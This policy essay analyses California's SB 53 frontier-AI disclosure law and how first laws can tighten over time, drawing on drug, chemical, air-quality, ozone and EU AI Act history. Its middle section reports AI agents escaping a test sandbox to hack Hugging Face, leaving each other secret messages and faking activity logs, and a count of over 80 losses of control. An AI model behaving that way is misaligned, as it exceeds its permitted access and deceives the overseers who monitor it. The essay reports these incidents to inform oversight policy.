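Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure usually fails because it depends on lawmakers choosing the right information, companies presenting it well, and people reading, understanding and acting on it. Most people skip the loan documents and privacy policies that such laws produce. Lawmakers keep passing these laws because disclosure costs the government little, provokes little opposition and looks like action. When disclosure fails, they tend to require more of it. This is a version of the argument that incremental rules become the limit of regulation, since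 a legislature that has required disclosure can claim to have dealt with the problem.

They mainly criticize disclosure to ordinary people facing complicated choices, whereas journalists, investors and regulators were the main users of the toxics and mortgage data. SB 53 also depends on experts, so it would not matter if no ordinary ChatGPT user ever opened OpenAI's safety framework.

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) compared more than a dozen American disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure*. They found that disclosure works when people can easily fit the information into decisions they already make, and when companies notice the change in those decisions and respond. In Los Angeles, for example, diners see a restaurant's hygiene grade in its window as they choose where to eat, and a restaurant with a C loses customers. The color-coded terrorism alerts that the federal government introduced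 in 2002 failed because they gave people nothing specific to do.

### What SB 53 has produced so far

SB 53 generates five kinds of information. The table draws on the statute's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, and on a summary by the law firm ZwillGen.

| Information | What the public sees | Can officials pass it to legislators? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | The text, with any redactions | Already public |
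| Transparency reports on new models | The text, with any redactions | Already public |
| Summaries of risk from models used inside the company | Nothing | The statute does not list them among the reports officials may pass on |
| Critical safety incident reports | Anonymized, combined information, yearly from 2027 | Yes, if they choose to |
| Whistleblower reports | Anonymized, combined information, yearly from 2027 | Yes, if they choose to |

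The frameworks are the main public result, and they give outsiders promises to check. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The accusation would have had less basis without a published framework, but the dispute also shows how hard it is to prove that a company broke a promise it drafted itself.

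The frameworks are much harder to compare than pounds of pollution. The state's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* (Cal OES), calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But each developer picks its own danger thresholds and tests, so a reporter would have no common unit for ranking them. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions", while catastrophic risk requires verified compliance.

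It is also unclear how much the state has received in private. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

### Did the 2026 incidents count?

The hearing was about the most serious test of SB 53 so far. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

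Three of SB 53's four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody was hurt. That leaves a model deceiving its developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the conditions for this fourth kind and thought it doubtful that the attack met them all:

- *The model used deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring.* When they wrote in July, nothing public showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August the research group METR reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes this condition much easier to meet.
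- *This happened outside a test designed to provoke deception.* KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not deception, so Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met.
- *The incident showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.* They considered this the hardest to satisfy. The attack did limited financial damage, far short of a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it.

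Snow gave his opinion before METR published its findings, so the case for reporting is now stronger than the one he rejected. His office did not publicly change its position. In September a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of these incidents triggered the California law. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any developer filed one anyway.

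Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack came from the victim, from OpenAI and from investigators OpenAI gave access to. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to examining events between June 26 and July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. Both groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

A mandatory report might have added little, because it has to contain only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved a model in internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar incidents had happened before. They recommend giving state agencies the power to investigate and to decide what reports must contain.

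SB 53 did help in one respect, because it gave people a specific definition to criticize. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill, asked California to extend it to models in training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In a September order, Governor Newsom asked agencies how to make developers report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The November proposals would widen reporting and cut the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

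These proposals to strengthen a disclosure law rest on evidence that the law did not collect. How much the changes would reveal depends on the new definition. OpenAI suggested covering conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Under that definition, an agent that broke out of its test environment but attacked nobody might still go unreported.

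### What the first summaries will contain

From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must be anonymized and aggregated, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general must produce a similar report on whistleblowers' complaints.

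These reports cannot do what the Toxics Release Inventory did, because they will not name companies. Readers might guess which developer an incident involved, since few developers are large, but they could not rank developers or follow one over time. The yearly report also excludes the quarterly summaries of risk from internal models, even though the Hugging Face attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

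If the state keeps to its reading of the definition, the first report could list no incidents for 2026. Opponents of stricter rules could cite that as a sign that the danger is small, and supporters as proof that the definition is useless. The supporters would have the better argument, because the public already knows of several incidents that the definition does not cover.

Later reports could contain even less information. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule instead of the state's, even if the federal rule doesn't require developers to send reports to California.

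### The attorney general's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight. It also says that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

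That number is the most striking evidence about loss of control that any state has obtained. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* notes that it was higher than anything OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself and that they are not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial.

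The count came from Bonta's own inquiry, not from SB 53 reports. He had opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. He got little detail in return. The complaint describes OpenAI's response as public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

SB 53 has no visible part in the legal claims either. The complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention it, and the caption cites only two California laws, both far older than the AI industry. The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers a community.

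Bonta relied on the older laws rather than SB 53, although the complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and ignoring its own policies, and SB 53 covers similar conduct. It forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and lets him seek penalties from large developers that break their own frameworks. One likely reason he used the older laws is that they do not require him to connect OpenAI's conduct to a catastrophe of the size SB 53 describes.

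Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI would owe $400,000, which is negligible for a company of its size. The other remedies matter more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. If he won such an order, a general law would have imposed a duty to act on a frontier developer before any AI safety law did.

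The investigation resembles the Boston Fed's study more than it resembles SB 53. In both, officials with access to a company or an industry asked for facts that routine disclosure had not supplied. But the Boston Fed put the same questions to many lenders. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No other developer has published a comparable count, so people outside the companies cannot tell whether more than 80 losses of control is unusually bad.

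## Whether a first law builds an agency able to do more

Attorney General Bonta could question OpenAI because his department already had investigators and subpoena power, neither of which SB 53 created. But a first law can create this kind of capacity, and the agency it builds may matter more than its rules.

An agency needs staff, expertise, legal powers, data and a good reputation. If California passed the imagined Testing Act tomorrow, someone in the state government would have to judge whether a laboratory had tested a model properly, compare the results with those of earlier models, and defend a refusal in court. An office that had spent five years reading incident reports might manage much of this, even if the law requiring the reports was weak. It would also have its own reasons to ask for more power. Without such an office, opponents could fairly object that nobody in California knew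 how to administer the Act.

### Drug safety, 1906 to 1938

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled food and drugs from interstate commerce. Medicines containing alcohol, opium, cocaine or certain other dangerous substances had to list them on the label, but nobody had to test whether a medicine was safe. The Bureau of Chemistry, an existing scientific office in the Department of Agriculture that later became the FDA, enforced the Act. Its chief, Harvey Wiley, had campaigned for the law, which added inspectors and court cases to the bureau's work in chemistry.

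In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the Supreme Court narrowed the Act, holding that it banned false statements about what a drug contained but not false claims that it cured disease. Congress banned those claims too the next year, but officials had to prove that the seller intended to defraud.

By 1933 the FDA wanted a new law. Its staff drew on decades of enforcement to put together an exhibit of harmful products that they could do little about, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. Reporters called the exhibit the "Chamber of Horrors". Even so, Congress went four years without passing a bill.

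In autumn 1937, the Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. It had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing whether the mixture was safe. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

Selling an untested and deadly medicine was not in itself illegal. The FDA could seize Massengill's product as mislabelled because the company had called it an "elixir", which meant it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to act. The FDA sent out almost its entire field staff of 239 inspectors and chemists, who recovered most of the 240 gallons Massengill had made.

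The Secretary of Agriculture then reported to Congress on the deaths and on the accident of wording that had let the FDA respond. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of June 1938 required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. They could sell it after sixty days unless the agency objected. Earlier versions of the bill had not included this review.

The deaths might have produced a new law even without the FDA. But the agency's staff tracked down the bottles and could explain exactly which power they had lacked. That probably helped turn public anger into a rule that addressed the cause.

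Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) explains why the FDA's influence kept growing afterward. He argues that an agency's power depends on its statutes and also on what doctors, scientists, legislators and companies believe about its competence and motives. After 1938, FDA reviewers began to consider whether drugs worked, although the new Act mentioned only safety. Congress made effectiveness a legal requirement in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in other countries. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the drug off the American market. On this account, Congress was partly writing into law what the agency already did.

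An agency that guards its reputation may also become too cautious. People blame the FDA more readily for approving a dangerous drug than for delaying a useful one. Someone who fears excessive AI regulation could therefore see the FDA's history as a warning.

### Toxic chemicals, 1976 to 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 looked much stronger than the 1906 drug law because it let the EPA restrict or ban any chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk". Yet over the next forty years the agency restricted only a handful of the roughly 62,000 chemicals already on the market when the Act took effect.

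One obstacle was getting data. Before the EPA could order a company to test a chemical, it generally had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it, and it often could not show either without tests.

Asbestos should have been the easiest case, because scientists had known for decades that it caused cancer. The EPA spent ten years preparing a rule to phase out almost all asbestos products and issued it in 1989. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

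The Act required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" rule that would give adequate protection. The court held that the agency therefore had to assess milder options, such as warning labels, before it could justify a ban. It also objected to the cost, estimating that for some products companies would have spent $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives.

The EPA did not ban another existing chemical under the Act for the next 25 years. If it could not ban asbestos even with scientists and a large body of evidence, it had little hope of banning anything else.

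Congress rewrote the Act in 2016. It removed the "least burdensome" requirement, made it easier for the EPA to order testing, and set deadlines for reviewing chemicals. Chemical companies supported the change, partly because states had begun to restrict chemicals themselves and partly because customers had lost confidence in the federal system. The EPA's failure therefore contributed to a stronger law, but only after four decades. In 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported into the United States.

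### Why the FDA grew and the EPA got stuck

Discretion in using its powers probably matters more to a new agency than having a broad law. The FDA had a narrow law in 1937 but could use its powers without first proving that no milder measure would work, whereas the EPA had a broad law but had to justify almost every step to a court.

The FDA also had a failure it could document, because the elixir killed identifiable people within weeks and inspectors could trace each bottle. Asbestos usually kills decades after exposure, and it is often impossible to say which chemical caused a particular cancer. The FDA's budget mattered too, since with only a few inspectors it could not have traced the elixir across the country.

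Two cases cannot show how often weak laws produce strong agencies, but they suggest checking whether an AI office can write rules, investigate failures and pay for experts, and whether judges are likely to defer to it.

### California's emergency office and New York's finance department

SB 53 sends incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Governor Newsom's proposed 2026–27 budget would give the office two positions and $618,000 a year for this work, out of 1,914 positions and a budget of $3 billion, according to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The agenda also lists three proposed positions and $668,000 for helping local governments plan the rescue of pets in evacuations.

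The state's Department of Justice, which Bonta runs, would get eight positions and $2.2 million for SB 53. As of March, legislators had approved neither request. The Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee also notes that the estimates for SB 53 left out the emergency office's costs because late amendments changed the bill. Legislators therefore passed it without an estimate of what reading the reports would cost.

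The emergency office has some related expertise because it oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. In August 2026 the Governor of California (2026) ordered a new program there to use AI to find software flaws and respond to attacks. The program could bring in people who understand what AI agents can do to a network, but their job would be to defend the state's systems, not to judge developers' safety practices.

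At least one specialist, Michael Chen, has joined the office, according to the author list given by Ziosi. He helped write the Carnegie group's report on SB 53 while at Oxford. The same list shows how hard the state has to compete for such people. Dean Ball, who advised the group, is now at OpenAI, and Cuéllar is at Anthropic.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives state officials more power. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules under the Act. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it is used to examining large companies. The new office will receive developers' safety reports, which the original bill would have sent to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations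 (RAISE Act)*. It will also enforce parts of the Act, and Davis Polk notes that it can accept federal rules in place of the state's own for incident reporting.

New York's office can make rules, so if incident reports turned out too short to be useful, it could probably require more detail without asking the legislature. In California, legislators would have to amend SB 53. But the New York office's rules can only carry out the existing Act, and a developer could sue if a rule went further, as asbestos manufacturers sued the EPA.

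### SB 813 and AB 1405

California's two auditor laws, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, are meant to build capacity outside the government. Both assign the work to the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's own hiring, purchasing and technology.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | State designation of expert AI auditors as independent verification organizations | A public registry of AI auditors |
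| Deadline | Criteria and procedures by January 1, 2028 | Registry by January 1, 2029 |
| Effect on auditors | Voluntary, but designated auditors must report to the state each year | From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state law |
| Effect on developers | None has to hire an auditor | None has to hire an auditor |
| Who pays the state's costs | The law sets aside no money | Auditors' annual fees, once the legislature releases them |

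The table is based on the text of the first law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and the official digest of the second in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

Earlier versions of SB 813 were much stronger. The January 2026 version would have created a state commission and let designated auditors certify AI models and revoke those certifications, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). By July the bill called for a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The commission would have been part of the Business and Consumer Services Agency, whose new head, Rohit Chopra, had run the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

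Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and the state standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed these changes but still opposed the bill. The Senate had passed an earlier version 31 to 7, and the final version passed 37 to 0. California got a process for approving private bodies instead of an official body that could have developed its own expertise.

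Even so, the laws could remove an obstacle to stricter rules. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) reviews several California bills, including SB 53, that lost their audit requirements before passing. It quotes a letter in which business groups, including the state Chamber of Commerce and CCIA, called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". The committee concluded that the main problem was the lack of a system for deciding who could audit and by what standards. MLex (2026) similarly described the two laws as a first step toward audit requirements.

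This kind of claim fits Pahle and colleagues' test for a ratchet, because the committee identified the barrier, a shortage of qualified auditors, before anyone knew what would happen next. If the business groups meant what they wrote, some of them should drop their opposition to mandatory audits once California has a working registry. If they raise new objections instead, the shortage was probably not the barrier.

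The Business Software Alliance thinks California has the order wrong and that legislators should decide which uses of AI need outside checks before they set up a system for auditors. It also points out that SB 813 does not require auditors to have minimum experience or to prove that their methods work. A weak auditor could gain credibility from the state's approval, which would damage the system's reputation early on.

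### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

Under SB 813, a developer may choose its auditor and pay it market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but the auditor still wants to be hired again. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reported.

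AB 1405 forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets them start negotiating as soon as the audit ends.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this pressure can be serious and that governments can reduce it. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other teams repeat some of their measurements.

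Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the regulator made several changes at once, the study cannot show how much each one mattered.

Judging whether a model's safeguards are adequate is harder than measuring smoke, so repeat checks may work less well for AI. But California could assign and pay auditors the way Gujarat did, and Newsom's advisers suggested in November that the state consider assigning them. That would require more staff and money than SB 813 provides.

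### Have the new bodies shaped later proposals?

The emergency office had a chance to influence California's November 2026 recommendations. According to the Governor of California, the Government Operations Agency consulted the office and four outside experts while preparing the recommendations. Three of the experts had worked for the federal government, including one who advised the United States AI Safety Institute. Much of the expertise therefore came from outside the state government, and the Governor did not say in the announcement what the emergency office contributed.

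The public statements of California's emergency services office suggest a modest role. After the Hugging Face attack, the office defended SB 53's limits, while other people campaigned for a wider law. In 1937, by contrast, the FDA used a technicality to act against a dangerous product, then told Congress that it should not have needed one.

SB 813 has had a clearer influence. Under the November recommendations, the state would license independent verification organizations, which SB 813 had defined ten weeks earlier. But Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts, had already proposed licensed private regulators for AI in a 2019 paper with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, so she could have recommended them even if SB 813 had failed.

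It is also too early to expect much. New York's office has no law to enforce until January, and California's registry may be years away, although Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up both auditor laws. Congress could end the process early. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from requiring incident reports from AI developers, which would leave California's emergency office with little information to learn from.

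## Laws written to tighten over time

Even if California's emergency office became expert at reading incident reports, it could still wait years for legislators to act on them. Some laws shorten that wait with an escalation clause, which tightens the law, or forces a decision on whether to tighten it, without a new campaign. Environmental and energy laws contain five main kinds of escalation clause.

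| Kind | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | An agency must reconsider a limit every few years | Air quality limits |
| Automatic default | A strict rule takes effect if the agency misses a deadline | Hazardous waste in landfills |
| Expert panel | Scientists report regularly, and governments then decide whether to tighten | Chemicals that damage the ozone layer |
| Ban on weakening | An agency may tighten a standard but not loosen it | Appliance efficiency |
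| Delayed duty | The law sets a strict requirement now and starts it later | Car exhaust |

Required reviews and deadlines backed by a default differ most in what happens when an agency fails to act. The old limit stays in force if the agency skips a review, but the strict rule takes effect if it misses a deadline backed by a default.

### Air quality and the five-year review

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to limit common air pollutants to a level that protects public health, regardless of the cost to industry. Since 1977 it has also required the agency to review each limit every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. If the EPA misses a deadline, anyone can ask a federal court to order it to finish the review, though the court cannot set the limit itself.

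The limit on lead in air shows how little a schedule can achieve by itself. The EPA set it at 1.5 micrograms per cubic meter in 1978, and six review deadlines passed before it changed. The agency studied the question around 1990 but proposed no change. In 2004 campaigners in Missouri, home to a large lead smelter, sued over the missed reviews, and a court set a deadline. In 2008 the EPA cut the limit by 90%, to 0.15 micrograms. It reviewed the limit again in 2016 and left it unchanged.

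Regulators have given more regular attention to fine particles, the soot small enough to lodge deep in the lungs. The table gives the yearly average limit in micrograms per cubic meter.

| Year | Limit | What the EPA did |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 15 | Set the first limit |
| 2006 | 15 | Kept it against its scientific committee's advice, but tightened the separate daily limit |
| 2012 | 12 | Cut it, under a court-ordered deadline |
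| 2020 | 12 | Kept it |
| 2024 | 9 | Cut it, after a new administration reopened the 2020 decision |

The limit fell by 40 percent in 27 years, but neither cut came from the EPA simply keeping to its schedule.

Industry groups and several states challenged the 2024 cut. The EPA, by then under President Trump, asked the court to throw out the agency's own rule, arguing that it should have considered costs, according to ELR's *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The federal appeals court in Washington unanimously refused on June 26, 2026. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) explains that this stopped the agency from dropping the limit without following the usual process for changing a rule. The Kentucky Attorney General and officials from other states have asked the Supreme Court to review the decision.

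The court also held that the EPA may revise a limit between scheduled reviews without the "thorough review" that the five-year schedule requires. Harvard EELP's *Quick Takes* presents this as a way to respond faster to new science. But Brittany Pemberton, a lawyer quoted by Bracewell (2026), noted that the current EPA wanted to reconsider the 2024 limit, so the agency could first use this power to loosen it.

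The lower limit has changed little so far. States must write cleanup plans for the areas that the EPA lists as exceeding it, but the agency missed its February 2026 deadline for that list, according to ALL4, an environmental consultancy. The five-year clause requires a decision on the limit, but the EPA can still delay the steps that put it into effect.

### Hazardous waste and the threat of a total ban

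In 1984 Congress did not trust the EPA to stop companies from burying dangerous waste. The agency's previous head, Anne Gorsuch, had resigned a year earlier during a scandal over toxic waste cleanup. The agency had also met only about 14 percent of the deadlines Congress had set, according to a 1985 study by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute.

Congress therefore wrote the consequences of delay into the law. It banned land disposal of untreated hazardous waste in stages, starting with solvents and dioxins in November 1986 and setting a deadline of May 8, 1990, for the last group. For each group, the EPA could replace the ban with a treatment standard, and waste that met it could still go to a landfill. If the EPA had no standard ready by the final deadline, companies could not put the remaining wastes on land at all.

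Lawyers call this kind of default a "hammer". Companies usually gain when an agency is slow, but here they stood to lose their landfills, so they wanted the EPA to finish on time. The agency signed the last set of standards on May 8, 1990.

Congress also left some ways around the ban. Two of the earlier groups had a softer default, which let landfills keep taking a waste if its producer certified that no practical treatment existed. The EPA left some wastes to that default. It could also postpone a ban for up to two years if the country lacked the capacity to treat a waste. These exceptions weakened the law but made the threat of a ban easier to believe, because without them Congress would probably have stepped in before factories had to shut.

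A "hammer", a rule that takes effect automatically if an agency misses a deadline, can still fail if the agency denies that it was triggered. In 2007 Congress told the Department of Energy to finish a new rule on light bulbs by January 2017. If it did not, a ban on bulbs that gave less than 45 lumens per watt, which included nearly all traditional ones, would start in 2020. Congress later restricted the department's spending on bulb standards, and the department did not issue the rule. In 2019, under President Trump, the department declared that the conditions for the ban had not been met. It reversed that view in 2022, under President Biden, and full enforcement began in 2023, more than three years late.

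### How the ozone treaty went from half to zero

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. At first it required industrialized countries to halve their use of the main group, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), by the end of the 1990s. But its authors expected to learn more, so they included a procedure for changing the numbers:

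1. Panels of scientists, engineers and economists report to the member governments at least every four years.
2. The governments meet to consider whether the cuts are still adequate.
3. They try to agree unanimously. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt an adjustment, subject to a further condition meant to protect large groups of countries.
4. The adjustment binds every member about six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it. No parliament has to ratify it.

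The governments used the procedure in 1990 to replace the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. In 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

Governments had to vote to change the limits after receiving the expert findings, but the procedure let a change take effect without each country ratifying it. Adding chemicals the treaty did not already cover still required ratification. Members agreed in 2016 to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, a group of CFC substitutes that warm the climate, but the United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022.

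The treaty's procedure may not have been the main reason it succeeded. Researchers had linked CFCs to the Antarctic ozone hole by 1988, and that year DuPont, the largest producer, which expected to sell the substitutes, announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments might still have ended CFCs under a clumsier treaty, though probably later. AI developers have no comparable substitute to sell in place of their most capable models.

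The treaty also lets any member adopt stricter rules than the common ones, so countries that wanted to move faster did not have to wait for the vote.

### Appliance law is both a ratchet and a ceiling

By the mid-1980s California and several other states had their own efficiency standards for appliances, and manufacturers wanted a single national set. Congress gave them one in 1987. The law lets the Department of Energy raise a standard but not lower it, and it bars states from setting their own standards for products the federal rules cover unless the department grants a waiver.

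Tightening standards over time has worked well for refrigerators. The standards limited a typical new model to about 976 kilowatt-hours a year in 1990, 686 in 1993 and 476 in 2001.

It has also held up against an administration that wanted a weaker standard. In January 2001, days before President Clinton left office, the department raised the minimum efficiency rating for home air conditioners from 10 to 13. The Bush administration tried to lower it to 12. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), a federal appeals court ruled that the department could not weaken the new standard after publishing it, even though it had not yet taken effect. The minimum of 13 applied from 2006.

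A law written to tighten over time can still stall, as the federal standard for gas furnaces did. The 1987 law required new furnaces to turn at least 78 percent of their fuel into useful heat from 1992. The Department of Energy's next standard raised this only to 80 percent and did not take effect until 2015. Massachusetts asked for permission to require 90 percent, but the department refused in 2010, so the state remained bound by the national standard.

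In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 34 of the department's deadlines and found that it had missed all of them, some by as much as 15 years. Such delays do more harm when the federal standard is a ceiling, because states can't set stricter rules in the meantime. An AI law with this combination would be protected from a hostile agency, but it would still need a diligent agency to meet its deadlines.

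A ban on weakening standards does not bind Congress either. In May 2025 President Trump signed resolutions that Congress had passed by simple majorities, cancelling several recent appliance rules, including a stricter standard for tankless gas water heaters.

### Duties that start later

Legislators often find it easier to approve a strict rule that starts after the next election. In 1970 Congress required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 1975, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxides by 1976. The car companies said they could not meet the deadlines. The EPA gave them an extra year in 1973, and Congress granted more delays in 1974 and 1977. The standards for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide took effect five or six years late, and Congress relaxed the target for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 grams per mile to 1.0. Even so, most new American cars had catalytic converters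 by 1975, because the EPA had set interim limits when it granted the 1973 delay.

The European Union's AI Act has followed a similar path. It became law in August 2024, and its strictest rules for products cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or identifies people for the police. These rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, on July 27, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them.

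| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Systems used in listed areas, such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems built into products that already have EU safety rules | August 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The official reason for the delay was that Europe was not ready. The technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. Enforcing the duties anyway could have left companies guessing what the law required. But the people responsible for the preparations faced no penalty for being late, and companies gained from the delay.

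The postponement also exempts some systems permanently. The Act generally applies to a high-risk system already on sale only if its design later changes significantly. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

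The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, originally suggested that the duties for systems in the listed areas start six months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2, 2027, according to its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Legislators kept only the final date. This gave companies more certainty, but the duties can no longer start sooner if the standards are ready early.

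The Omnibus rolled back parts of the law but strengthened others. Starting on December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also gave the EU's AI Office new powers to investigate and fine companies.

Illinois has also delayed its most demanding duty. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law takes effect in January 2027 but that yearly outside audits begin on January 1, 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the gap as time to build auditing expertise. Europe allowed two years to prepare and missed the date. If qualified auditors are scarce in late 2027, developers will have the same argument for postponement in Illinois. California's registry of auditors is not due until a year after the Illinois audits begin.

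### Reviews and thresholds in AI law

SB 53's only regular update clause requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions that determine which companies the law covers. Ziosi and her co-authors consider the choice of companies one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

The clause does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so Newsom's proposal to widen that definition after the Hugging Face attack came through a separate order. The yearly recommendations could also lead to a narrower law. Under the text reproduced by AGORA, the department must align its advice with any definition in federal law, as far as this fits SB 53's purposes. If Congress chose a higher computing threshold, the department might advise California to adopt it.

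The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to assess every year whether to add to the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and to examine other parts of the Act in 2028 and 2029. But *Article 112* requires the Commission to propose amendments only "if necessary".

The first yearly review appeared in May 2026 and found little to change. The Commission reviewed 3,791 reported AI incidents, the latest from May 2025, and judged that about 30 percent of them deserved further examination. Most of the member states it consulted thought it too early to amend either list, since the high-risk rules had not taken effect and nobody was yet enforcing the bans. One state suggested banning AI systems intended to create or spread malware. The Commission thought other EU laws probably covered the danger and put the idea aside for monitoring.

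The review identified one possible gap in the rules on sexual images made without consent. The EU closed it seven weeks later by adopting the new ban in the Omnibus. The review may have supported a ban that was already coming rather than prompted it, since the Omnibus had been under negotiation since November 2025 and the regulation itself cites the widespread use of systems that make such images.

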